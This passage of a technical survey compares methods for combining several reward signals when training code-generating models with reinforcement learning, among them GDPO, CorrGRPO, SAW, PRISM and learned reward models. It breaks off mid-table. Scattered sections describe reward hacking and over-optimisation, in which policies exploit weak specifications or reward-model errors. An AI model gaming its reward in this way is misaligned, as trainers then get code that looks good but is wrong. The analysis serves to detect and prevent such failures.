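Normalising the total also hides how many signals a program satisfied. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show this with groups of two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the total rewards are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and each rollout is 0.5 away from it. If they are 0 and 2, the distances double, but so does the standard deviation:

```
totals (0, 1):   ±0.5 / 0.71 = ±0.71
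totals (0, 2):   ±1.0 / 1.41 = ±0.71
```

Liu and colleagues divide by G − 1 inside the square root. Dividing by G would give ±1 in both cases. Either way, the training update reinforces a program that satisfies both signals only as strongly as one that satisfies a single signal.

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, normalises each signal within the group before adding:

```
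A_k,i = (r_k,i − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)          for each signal k
S_i   = w_1 · A_1,i + … + w_n · A_n,i
A_i   = (S_i − batch mean of S) / (batch standard deviation of S + ε)
```

The last line uses the whole batch, which contains the groups for many tasks. This step stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds signals, and without it some runs failed to converge. The next table shows S for groups of two with equal weights.

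| Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies neither | Satisfies tests only | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Satisfies neither | Satisfies both | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Satisfies tests only | Satisfies both | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Satisfies tests only | Satisfies analyser only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO separates the second row from the others, but it does not help with the last row, in which the signals conflict. With two equally weighted pass-or-fail signals, if every response's rewards add up to 1, the second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the normalised values have opposite signs and cancel. This also happens in a similar group of three with rewards (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages there.

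GDPO also makes the effective weights match the written ones for signals that vary, since those signals now have the same standard deviation. In the group of four programs above, S would be −0.8 for A, +0.8 for B, −0.4 for C and +0.4 for D. Program D, which passes more tests, now scores higher than C. Tests have three times the analyser's influence, and the proofs still contribute nothing.

Leaving out GRPO's division would also separate totals of (0, 1) from (0, 2). Liu and colleagues tried this when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the share of outputs with the right format was 80.7% with GDPO, 76.3% with GRPO, and 0% with GRPO without the division.

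### GDPO's coding experiment

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems for 400 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. The rewards were the fraction of tests passed and a gated length reward, which was 1 if the response had at most 4,000 tokens and its program passed every test. In a second pair of runs, they added a reward for code that compiled and ran without an error. Each cell below gives the GRPO result followed by the GDPO result.

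| Problems | Tests passed, two rewards | Tests passed, three rewards | Too long, three rewards | Errors, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% → 68.3% | 68.1% → 67.8% | 11.2% → 8.5% | 20.3% → 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% → 65.8% | 65.6% → 65.6% | 19.3% → 15.8% | 3.9% → 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% → 71.2% | 69.5% → 69.4% | 16.9% → 13.6% | 2.5% → 1.8% |
| Taco | 45.1% → 48.4% | 44.4% → 45.1% | 14.7% → 10.6% | 30.0% → 28.0% |

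With two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With three, it brought no clear gain in tests passed, but fewer responses were too long and fewer programs stopped with an error.

Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's own test results on all four sets, by 3.3 points on Taco. This may be because equal weighting cuts the influence of tests from a half to a third wherever all three rewards vary. A designer who adds a signal under GDPO should therefore reconsider the other weights.

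Other teams have since used GDPO as a baseline, with mixed results. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of four sizes and averaged each model's scores over four coding benchmarks. GDPO beat GRPO by 1.6 points on the largest model, but the two differed by at most 0.2 points on the other three.

### Why an easy signal can still win

A model can progress faster on one reward than on another even when both have equal influence on the training update. In a mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The models learned to write short responses within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell.

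Reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit on AIME, a set of competition problems. The change was at most 1.3 points with either algorithm. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Short responses are easy to produce, so the model can learn to write them even from a weak reward.

A gate that counted length only for correct answers worked better. With it, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Reducing the length weight then produced steadily more long responses, as expected.

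The same could happen with code, where avoiding warnings may be much easier than passing tests. GDPO would not prevent this, so the reward may still need a gate.

### How normalisation amplifies noise

GDPO treats a tiny difference the same as a large one. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with groups of four rollouts. The next table adapts this example to code, with equal weights for a proof and a style score.

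| Program | Proof | Style score | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | +1.73 | +0.32 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | −0.49 | +0.84 |
| C | 0 | 0.95 | −0.62 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | 0.95 | −0.62 | −0.58 |

Program A is the only one with a proof, but GDPO ranks B above it because B's code is slightly tidier. The style scores differ by at most 0.1, but dividing them by their standard deviation of 0.035 increases the largest difference to 2.8.

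He and colleagues show that GRPO has the reverse problem. If one rollout happens to score 0.03 below average on a nearly mastered reward, that shortfall can cancel a 0.03 gain on a reward that the policy is just starting to learn.

Normalisation also amplifies rare verdicts. If one rollout in a group of G differs from the rest on a pass-or-fail signal, its normalised value has a size of √(G − 1), or 3.87 in a group of 16, when the standard deviation is computed by dividing by G. This helps the policy learn from a single genuine proof, but it amplifies a single false alarm just as much.

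Suppose 8 of 16 programs pass their tests, and the analyser wrongly flags one of those 8. With equal weights, GDPO gives the flagged program an advantage of 1 − 3.87 = −2.87. A program that fails its tests but draws no warning gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74, so training discourages the correct program more than the broken ones. GRPO would treat them equally, because both have a total reward of 1. The correct program ranks higher under GRPO if the analyser's weight is below the tests' weight, but under GDPO only if it is below 48% of the tests' weight.

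### CorrGRPO and the variance of a sum

CorrGRPO, which Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, changes only the divisor. To see how, start with the variance of two rewards added together. Squaring the distance from the mean produces a cross term, which is twice the covariance:

```
Var(R_1 + R_2) = Var(R_1) + Var(R_2) + 2 · Cov(R_1, R_2)
```

Covariance is positive when two rewards tend to be high for the same programs and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. For any number of rewards, the variance of the total is the sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs, counting each reward's variance as its covariance with itself. Here each R_l already includes its weight. Every covariance is also the product of two standard deviations and a correlation ρ, which lies between −1 and 1:

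```
Var(R) = sum over l and m of  Cov(R_l, R_m)
       = sum over l and m of  σ_l · σ_m · ρ_lm
```

GRPO divides by the square root of this sum. When rewards rise and fall together, their covariances are positive, so the divisor grows and the advantages shrink. But a reward with a large numerical range can dominate the sum. Hu and colleagues give an example with four rollouts and three rewards. The first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, while the third has a correlation of only 0.11 with each of them. The third reward's variance is 14.17, which is 91.1% of the total of 15.55.

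CorrGRPO leaves out the standard deviations and adds up only the correlations:

```
A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / ( sqrt( sum over l and m of ρ_lm ) + ε )
```

A reward that doesn't vary within the group counts as 0. In the example, the sum is 3 + 2 × (0.98 + 0.11 + 0.11) = 5.4. The divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so all four advantages become 1.7 times as large.

CorrGRPO increases every signal's contribution by the same factor, so it does not rebalance the signals within a group. The third reward has an effective weight of 82% both before and after. Hu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their method keeps the direction of each group's update and changes only its size. This changes how much each group counts compared with the others in the batch.

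With a single reward, the sum of correlations is 1, and CorrGRPO becomes GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. With several rewards, the correlations may make little difference. In one training run with equal rewards for running without an error and for passing every test, about 94% of programs ran without an error, while the share passing every test rose from 36% to 54%. By Hu and colleagues' formula, the two rewards in a group with those averages would have a correlation of 0.19 at first and 0.27 later, which raises the divisor by only 3.5%. Much of CorrGRPO's effect may therefore come from removing the division by the standard deviation. Training with plain GRPO without that division would test this, but the main comparison doesn't include such a run.

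### CorrGRPO's coding results

The code reward in these experiments has seven parts:

| Part | Weight |
|---|---|
| Required response format | 0.05 |
| Valid syntax | 0.05 |
| Compiles | 0.05 |
| Runs without an error | 0.25 |
| Passes every test | 0.60 |
| Syntax tree resembles the reference solution's | 0.30 |
| Runs faster than the reference, if it passes every test | 0.20 |

None of the seven signals comes from a proof or from a static analyser that looks for defects. Several overlap by design, since a program must parse before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass tests.

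Hu and colleagues trained on 2,641 programming problems from LeetCodeDataset, with eight rollouts per problem. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. All columns except the last two give the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Training | LeetCodeDataset | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | LeetCode programs that run | Correct LeetCode programs faster than the reference |
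|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.91% | 78.66% | 76.40% | 20.57% | 80.70% | 44.35% |
| GRPO | 15.79% | 73.78% | 78.40% | 21.14% | 85.53% | 44.70% |
| GDPO | 16.23% | 76.83% | 79.60% | 22.86% | 84.21% | 41.28% |
| CorrGRPO | 24.12% | 78.66% | 78.60% | 24.57% | 80.70% | 51.42% |

CorrGRPO solved 55 of the 228 LeetCode test problems, well ahead of GDPO with 37 and GRPO with 36. Its other results were mixed. It only matched the untrained model on HumanEval, trailed GDPO on MBPP, and did not increase the share of LeetCode programs that ran. For the three smaller models, its lead over GRPO on LeetCode was two to five problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on LiveCodeBench with CorrGRPO than with GRPO.

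GRPO may also have been an unusually weak baseline. With the same model, DAPO reached 20.18% on LeetCodeDataset and another algorithm, CISPO, reached 21.93%. Adding CorrGRPO's divisor raised these scores to 21.93% and 25.00%, which is four and seven more problems solved. With the divisor, GDPO solved two more problems, but its average over the four benchmarks fell from 48.88% to 48.21%. The large gain over GRPO is therefore poor evidence of how much CorrGRPO would improve a well-tuned system.

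### Changing the weights during training

A policy usually masters some signals before others, so the best weights early in training may be wrong later. SAW, the method that He and colleagues propose, recalculates them for every batch. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is a signal's standard deviation divided by its mean:

```
CV_k = std(r_k) / mean(r_k)
w_k  = CV_k / (CV_1 + … + CV_n)
```

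SAW applies these weights to the rewards in GRPO or to the normalised values in GDPO. The designer can also multiply them by fixed weights to make some signals matter more.

For a signal with pass rate p and rewards of 0 or 1, CV is √((1 − p)/p), so the signal's weight rises as its pass rate falls. At the untrained model's pass rates in the REAL experiments on SafeSQL, SAW would have given tests a weight of 67% and the vulnerability detector 33%. Training on tests alone produced unsafe code in those experiments. If the policy had started drifting that way under SAW, the detector's weight would have risen, reaching 91% at the tests-only run's final pass rates.

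The same rule can give signals the wrong weight. If half of a policy's programs pass their tests and 1% obtain proofs, the proofs get 91% of the weight, even if those few programs exploit a weak specification. Scores can also vary little before the policy has mastered a signal. If nearly every program passes the same half of its tests, SAW reduces the weight on tests, although the policy still has much to learn from them.

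He and colleagues tested SAW on tool use and summarisation, with two rewards for each task, but not on code generation. The gains over the same algorithm with fixed weights were small. Tool-use accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. Summary scores rose from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO.

They also compared SAW with a method that Lu, Wang and colleagues developed for language models in 2025, which checks directly for conflicts between rewards. It calculates a separate gradient for each reward and gives more weight to rewards whose gradients point in the same direction as the overall update. On tool use, its accuracy was 0.1 to 0.8 points below SAW's. A training step for the 3-billion-parameter model took 344 seconds with this method under GRPO, compared with 119 for GRPO alone and 122 for SAW. Calculating the extra gradients at every step is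 slow, but they could still serve as an occasional check.

### Training a separate policy for each signal

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (July 2026), Liang, Zhong and colleagues avoid choosing the balance between rewards during training. Their system, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy for responses that do badly on any of them. Each policy is a version of the same language model with its own learned prefix.

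To write a response, PRISM combines the policies' logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities:

```
combined logits = α_1 · z_1 + … + α_n · z_n − γ · z_negative
with  α_1 + … + α_n − γ = 1
```

A user can change the weights α after training. With three rewards, Liang and colleagues gave one policy a weight of 0.55, the other two 0.25 each, and the negative policy 0.05. Whichever reward had the largest weight improved the most.

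This flexibility requires more computation, because three rewards need four versions of the model to run at every token, during training and afterwards. Running them in parallel keeps the delay close to that of a single model, but memory use and arithmetic still grow with the number of versions.

On a tool-use benchmark, PRISM scored 53.5% by the benchmark's own measure, compared with 52.1% for GDPO. On science questions, it had the best overall score for all three models. Its lead over the best alternative was 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 17.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, where much of the lead came from following the required format. The reported 8.0-point lead for Qwen2.5-1.5B seems wrong, because one of the averages does not match the three scores behind it. Recalculating that average reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

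Liang and colleagues did not test PRISM on code, which may be harder to mix. For example, one policy might write a query with a placeholder while another pastes the value into the query text. Either policy alone can produce a consistent program, but mixing them token by token could produce one that starts with one approach and finishes with the other. A policy trained only to avoid warnings may also learn to write very little, as REAL's did. PRISM might prevent this because it generates all its training rollouts from the combined policy and penalises failure on any reward.

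### A diagnostic routine

None of these methods removes the need to measure what each signal is doing. A trainer can do so from data that the run already produces:

1. Store every signal's raw verdict for every rollout, before applying weights or gates, and mark missing verdicts separately.
2. For each group, calculate each signal's standard deviation. Record how often a signal varies at all, and how often only one rollout differs from the rest.
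3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of signals within groups where both vary. Pooling different tasks can reverse the result.
4. Calculate each signal's effective weight from the values that the algorithm adds, which are raw rewards in GRPO and normalised ones in GDPO.
5. Calculate the correlation between each signal and the final advantage. If it is negative, the update is making programs that satisfy this signal less likely.
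6. Every few hundred steps, compute a separate gradient for each signal on a small batch. Effective weights describe the advantages, but the change to the model also depends on which tokens differ between programs.

For the group of four programs at the start of this section, the GRPO log would show effective weights of 23% for tests, 77% for the analyser and 0% for proofs. Tests and warnings are uncorrelated with each other. The correlation with the advantage is 0.29 for tests and 0.96 for warnings, so the update follows the analyser almost completely. With GDPO, these correlations become 0.95 for tests and 0.32 for warnings.

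A single group proves little, so the trainer should look for patterns that persist over many batches:

| Pattern in the log | Possible causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Every rollout satisfies a signal | The policy has mastered it, or has found a gap in it | Inspect some programs and run a stricter check |
| No rollout satisfies a signal | The task is too hard, or the check is broken | Run the reference solution, then consider partial credit |
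| A signal's effective weight far exceeds its written weight | Its values vary more than the others' | Rescale it or normalise the signals separately |
| One rollout often differs from all the others | Rare successes, rare defects or false alarms | Read these programs before using GDPO or SAW |
| Two signals nearly always agree | They measure the same property | Drop one or divide the weight between them |
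| Two signals usually disagree | A real trade-off, or an error in one signal | Inspect the programs, then repair the signal or add a gate |

The trainer should compare raw pass rates on held-out tasks before and after any change. The combined reward can rise simply because the new weights favour signals the policy already satisfies.

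## Training reward models on several kinds of feedback

Most of the methods described so far run their checks on every rollout. A trainer can instead run the checks once on a large collection of programs and train a reward model to predict the results from the text of the code. The reward model then scores the policy's programs, either alone or alongside the original checks.

A trained reward model is useful when the checks can't run. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) points out that tests need self-contained, executable code, and that code without external dependencies is very rare in real projects. Many tasks also have no tests, and existing tests can be slow to run. SecCoderX used a learned vulnerability detector partly to avoid such delays.

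A reward model also takes the task as input, so it can in principle judge a verdict in light of it. For example, it could learn to ignore the warning about servers that accept connections from any address when the task requires this, but only if its training data contains enough such tasks.

### What the model learns to predict

If the checks produce a number for each program, the trainer can fit the reward model to that number directly. If they only show which of two programs is better, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

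```
P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score(A) − score(B))))
```

Scores of 5 and 3 give a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 105 and 103. Only the difference between two scores matters, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself. This is harmless in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean, but it causes problems when a trainer adds the scores of two reward models, because their scales may differ widely.

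A trainer can score several properties in three ways. The first is to merge the results into a single number, for example by weighting tests at 0.6 and the analyser and verifier at 0.2 each, and train a model to predict it. Changing this weighting requires retraining the model. The second is to train a separate model for each property and combine their outputs with a formula. The third is to train one model that takes a program and the name of a property, such as "security", and returns a score for that property. The trainer must still combine the scores, but they all come from one set of parameters.

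### One model for a merged score

In *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024) used RLSQM, a rare case of training on static checks, to teach OpenAI's Codex model to write C# unit tests. They collected 62,103 methods from 82 open-source projects and tried training on both single and merged properties. Before this training, about 31% of the model's tests contained no assertion, and 37% never called the method they were supposed to test.

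Steenhoek and colleagues used a program to check each test's syntax tree for four properties: the test contains an assertion, calls the right method, does not repeat an assertion, and contains no conditional logic or exception handling. A test that didn't parse scored −1. Any other test scored 1 point for each property it had that was included in the reward, up to 4. The researchers trained a reward model to predict this score, then used PPO to train the policy on the predictions.

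The next table shows some results on methods from projects held out of training. The first row gives each column's best result among models trained on a single property.

| Properties in the reward | Contains an assertion | Calls the method | Repeats an assertion (lower is better) | Conditions or exception handling (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One property | 92.8% | 90.9% | 1.35% | 0.16% |
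| Assertion, no conditions | 96.8% | 91.5% | 1.22% | 0.06% |
| Call, no conditions | 96.5% | 90.8% | 0.55% | 0.03% |
| Assertion, call, no conditions | 88.0% | 76.1% | 0.78% | 0.42% |
| All four | 89.8% | 84.7% | 1.19% | 0.21% |

The model trained on all four properties did worse in every column than the model trained on only two of them (calling the method and avoiding conditions). Leaving aside the few tests that did not parse, these percentages imply an average four-property reward of about 3.73 for the four-property model and 3.87 for the two-property model. So the four properties were not in serious conflict, and training on their total reward failed to find a policy that scored higher on it.

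Steenhoek and colleagues suggest that the policy got stuck because adding properties creates more ways to earn a fairly high reward. The reward models had almost no error on validation data, although the policy may later have written tests unlike those in that data. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since the results come from single training runs. Training on one property after another was no more reliable. The second property improved or stayed nearly the same in six of twelve cases and got worse in the other six.

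RLSQM doesn't show that the reward model was necessary, because it doesn't compare the model with using the syntax-tree checks directly. The checks are fast, and Steenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used them this way. They preferred a reward model because it could also learn from human feedback and score code that the checker can't parse.

The reward also doesn't check whether a test compiles or passes, or how much code it covers. Steenhoek and colleagues left these checks to future work. If the policy tests an `Add` method by asserting that `Add(1, 1)` equals 5, the test earns all 4 points because it calls the method, contains one assertion and has no conditions.

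### Better labels and faster predictions

A reward model inherits the gaps in the checks that label its training data. In *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating LLMs*, Sakharova, Anand and Mezini (2025) tried to close some of these gaps. Their data came from APPS, a set of Python problems in which 2,012 of the 5,000 training tasks have only one test.

They generated more test inputs with symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of particular values. Take this function:

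```python
def label(n):
    if n < 0:
        return "negative"
    if n == 1000:
        return "jackpot"
    return "other"
```

The tool records the condition for each path through the code: `n` is negative, `n` is 1000, or `n` is any other number. A solver then finds a value for each path, such as −1, 1000 and 0. A person choosing a few test values could easily miss 1000.

Sakharova and colleagues could process 2,402 of the tasks this way. The typical task went from one test to five, although their text appears to swap the mean and median. The tool explores the paths of the reference solution, so it can miss a special case that appears only in the policy's program.

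They then sampled 100 programs per task, ran them on the new inputs, and labelled each as a compile error, a runtime error, a failed test or a pass. They trained two reward models to predict these labels, one starting from the reward model in CodeRL and one from a general code model. The table compares them with CodeRL's original reward model. The last column shows how often a policy solved a test problem in five attempts.

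| Reward model | Correct predictions | Policy's success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRL, further trained on the new labels | 42.5% | 4.37% |
| General code model, trained on the new labels | 34.5% | 3.44% |
| Original CodeRL | 31.0% | 4.23% |

The most accurate reward model produced the best policy, but its lead over CodeRL was only 0.14 points, or three or four of the 2,500 test problems. The second reward model predicted results better than CodeRL's but produced a worse policy than CodeRL's, which shows that a trainer cannot choose a reward model by its accuracy alone. The new policies also trained on fewer than half as many tasks as CodeRL's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

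In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge new unit tests without running them. The model separately predicts whether a test runs successfully, whether it increases the share of code lines covered, and whether it catches more mutants, which are small bugs that a tool deliberately inserts. They used 22,285 examples in Java, Python and Go.

The best version had an average F1 score of 0.69 on validation data. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found, and a perfect score is 1. A 22-billion-parameter version made all its predictions in under three hours, while building the projects and running the tests took several days.

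Bruches and colleagues also compared the predicted and measured shares of useful tests, meaning tests that run and improve at least one of the other two measures. For GPT-5, the predicted share (33%) was close to the measured share (36%), largely because errors for different languages cancelled out. The prediction was too low for Go tests (41% instead of 67%) and too high for Java tests (27% instead of 7%). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the predicted share was 27%, but the measured share was 8%.

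The reward model's error depends heavily on who wrote the tests. This matters in reinforcement learning because what the policy writes changes throughout training. Bruches and colleagues have not yet used their model as a reward.

### Asking for one property by name

Paul and colleagues built the most thorough example of a reward model that scores code on a named property. Their Themis models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, cover functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security in eight programming languages.

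The training data contains more than 350,000 pairs of programs. Many come from GitHub commits, where, for example, the version after a security fix counts as more secure than the version before it. Others come from programming contests or from correct answers into which a model inserted bugs. Most labels outside the contest data therefore reflect the intended effect of a developer's or language model's change, which no test or proof has confirmed.

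During training, 65% of the examples named one property, 20% listed all five, and 15% named none. Paul and colleagues evaluated the models on about 8,900 other pairs, where random guessing would be right half the time. They also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model in different ways:

| Version | All pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
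| One model, property named | 89.8% | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |
| Same model, all five properties listed | 88.2% | 90.9% | 81.1% | 92.0% | 82.5% | 91.4% |
| One model, trained without property names | 87.9% | 90.6% | 80.8% | 91.0% | 82.1% | 91.9% |
| Five separate models, each on its own property | – | 90.3% | 82.7% | 83.7% | 71.1% | 87.3% |
| Five models merged into one | 77.1% | 83.6% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 62.4% | 78.4% |

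The single model beat each separate model on the property that model was trained on, by 15 points for readability but only about 1 point for speed and correctness. Data about one property evidently helped with the others. Each separate model was also trained on much less data, so this doesn't show that separate models would do worse if every property had plenty of examples.

In the last row, "merged" means combining the parameters of five trained models into one. Paul and colleagues attribute the poor result to the models' different score scales. Keeping the five models separate and rescaling their outputs before adding them would avoid this problem, and the experiment is not evidence against that approach.

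Naming the property raised accuracy by only 1.9 points over a model trained without names. The benchmark probably understates the benefit because Paul and colleagues filtered out commits that served several purposes, so in many pairs one program is better in one intended way and the two differ little otherwise. Names would matter more in a pair where one program is faster and the other is more secure. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how the model handles conflicts between properties.

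They also don't report training a policy on Themis scores. Instead, they tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered to mislead a judge. The 8-billion-parameter version chose the correct program 72% to 75% of the time, depending on the language, and the largest version did so 81% to 83% of the time. During training, a policy would have many chances to find programs that the models misjudge.

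### Replacing tests during training

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a reward model's scores instead of test execution, and these policies did better than those trained on tests. The reward model predicts only functional correctness.

To collect training data, Zhu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and ordinary tests on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 carefully checked problems. They kept the rollouts generated after the first 100 steps and formed 52,574 pairs, each containing a program that passed every test and a program that failed at least one. They also added examples that matched a problem with code written for a different problem. Without these, the reward model penalised irrelevant code only mildly.

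CodeScaler starts from SkyworkRM, a general-purpose reward model. During reinforcement learning, a parser checks each program. Code that doesn't parse gets a reward of 0, and other code gets ln(1 + e^z), where z is the reward model's score. This keeps the reward for every program that parses above 0 without changing the programs' ranking. A score of −2 becomes 0.13, while a score of 10.94, the average for correct programs, stays almost the same.

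The next table shows the share of attempts that solved a problem, averaged across four coding benchmarks. All the trained policies used the DeepCoder problems. AceCodeRM is an earlier reward model for code.

| Reward | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| All tests passed | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| SkyworkRM | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| AceCodeRM | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| CodeScaler | 38.6% | 43.4% |

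Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's lead to its finer-grained scores, which can rank programs even when none of them passes every test. This is plausible, but a reward for the fraction of tests passed would also rank many of those programs, and the comparison doesn't include such a reward. The comparison also has no repeated runs, which makes the 1.6-point lead less certain than the 4.2-point lead.

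CodeScaler had also learned from test results on the same DeepCoder problems. It avoids running programs, but only after an earlier training run has executed thousands of them. On two other problem sets with automatically generated tests, it outperformed those tests by 0.6 to 2.2 points.

The strongest argument for a reward model is that it can score problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 such problems to the original 24,000, which raised the 8B policy's result by about 1 point, to 39.6%. The 14.6-point gain they report is measured against the untrained model and includes 13.6 points from training on the original problems.

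CodeScaler is also about ten times as fast as a method that writes new tests for every problem. It scored eight programs in 0.31 seconds, while generating and running eight tests took 3.20 seconds. About two thirds of that 3.20 seconds was spent writing the tests, so the published times imply that CodeScaler is about 3.5 times as fast when the tests already exist.

### Choosing an attempt is not training on its score

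A reward model or a set of tests can also choose among finished attempts without changing the policy. *R2E-Gym* (2025) does this for software agents on SWE-bench Verified, with 26 attempts per issue. An execution-based verifier, which writes and runs tests, chose attempts that resolved 43.7% of the issues. An execution-free verifier, a model that judges attempts without running them, reached 42.8%, and the two combined reached 51.0%.

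A gain of 7 points may seem surprising when both verifiers do about equally well. It is possible because they fail on different attempts. In this invented example, only attempt A is correct:

| Attempt | Generated tests passed | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 5 of 5 | 0.7 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.9 |
| D | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |

The tests can't separate A from B, so choosing by tests alone is correct half the time. The model always scores C highest, perhaps because it looks well written. But if the trainer keeps only the attempts that pass the most tests and then breaks the tie with the model's score, it selects A. If the model had also scored B above A, adding its score would have made the result worse than using tests alone.

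Selection puts less pressure on a verifier than training does. Suppose 1% of a policy's attempts contain a mistake that always gets the top score. At least one of 26 attempts will contain it on 1 − 0.99^26 = 23% of tasks, so selection can choose an attempt with the mistake. But selection leaves the policy's 1% rate unchanged, while training on the same score raises it with each update, until most attempts may contain the mistake.

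Published results for five reward models support this distinction. The first two columns below, from Zhu and colleagues, show the average success rate when each reward model chose the best of eight programs from a fixed model, and when it trained the 8B policy. The last column averages Paul and colleagues' results for the same reward models on misleading pairs in three languages.

| Reward model | Choosing the best of eight | Training a policy | Misleading pairs judged correctly |
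|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 41.2% | 29.3% | 57% |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.5% | 33.2% | 63% |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.2% | 35.4% | 63% |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.8% | 37.2% | 72% |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.2% | 38.6% | 73% |

SkyworkRM was second best at selection, but training with it produced the worst policy. The smallest CodeScaler model was worst at selection, yet training with it produced a better policy than training with SkyworkRM or AceCodeRM. Resistance to misleading code matches the training results much more closely than selection performance does. Five models, three of them from one family, are too few to establish a rule, and CodeScaler had the advantage of the parser check. However, when Zhu and colleagues gave SkyworkRM the same check and score formula, its policy's average rose only to about 32%.

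### When a policy learns the reward model's mistakes

Over-optimisation happens when a policy keeps raising its score from a reward model while the quality of its programs stalls or falls. The way CodeScaler scores long and short programs could lead to this. Among the programs it ranked highest in their groups, the incorrect ones were 28% longer than the correct ones. It also undervalued short solutions. For one problem about sorting coloured balls, it gave a short correct program 3.9 and an incorrect one 7.5.

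Tests stop influencing the policy once every rollout passes, but a reward model can still influence it by scoring those rollouts differently. If eight correct programs differ only in length and the reward model scores the longest one highest, GRPO will keep making the policy's code longer.

Zhu and colleagues checked for over-optimisation by extending one run from 250 to 650 steps. CodeScaler's score and the share of correct programs both kept rising, which is good evidence that the policy in that run had not begun raising its score at the expense of correctness. This check would not detect code that was correct but needlessly long.

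The other reward models did worse on the larger problem set. With SkyworkRM, training collapsed as responses became extremely long. The scores SkyworkRM gave fell rapidly at the same time, so the policy was not successfully exploiting it, and the collapse is better described as instability than over-optimisation. With AceCodeRM, performance declined throughout training. This looks more like over-optimisation, but confirming it would require showing that AceCodeRM's scores rose as performance fell.

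### Whether to keep the scores separate

Separate scores make these problems easier to find. Suppose a policy starts writing code with SQL injection vulnerabilities and its merged score stays high. The trainer can't tell whether the reward model missed the vulnerabilities or gave more weight to good test results. With separate scores, a high security score on a vulnerable program shows that the security scorer is at fault, and the trainer can retrain it alone. A single model that scores each named property also reveals the fault, but retraining it on security may change its other scores.

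Each additional learned score gives the policy something else to exploit. If three reward models each overrate 2% of bad programs, and their errors are independent, then 1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 5.9% of bad programs get at least one inflated score. When the scores are summed, one very large error can outweigh two accurate scores, so the trainer should limit each score to a fixed range.

Separate scores also don't settle how much each property should count. Themis can score a program's speed and security, but the trainer still has to decide how much extra speed would justify a vulnerability. If the trainer asks for one score on all five properties instead, the mix of examples in the training data determines the weights, so nobody chooses them and the trainer can't easily inspect them.

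A trainer can use fewer learned parts by keeping any exact check that takes little compute. CodeScaler uses a real parser for this reason. In its training runs, the share of invalid outputs rose to between 30% and 37% early on, then fell by step 250 to about 7% for the 8B policy and 1.3% for the 14B policy. The parser gave all of these invalid outputs a score of 0, whereas a reward model might have scored some of them highly.

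## Scheduling costly checks and handling missing verdicts

A parser checks a program almost instantly, but a proof attempt can take a solver a minute or more. A trainer who runs exact checks on thousands of rollouts has to decide which programs get the slow ones. Some checks also end without a verdict, and the trainer still has to give those programs a reward.

### A cascade of checks

In a cascade, each program goes through the checks from cheapest to most expensive and stops at the first one it fails. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 programs. Of these, 90% parse, 70% of those that parse pass the analyser, and 30% of those that pass the analyser pass their tests. With invented costs, the cascade works out as follows:

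| Check | Programs checked | Seconds each | Total seconds | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
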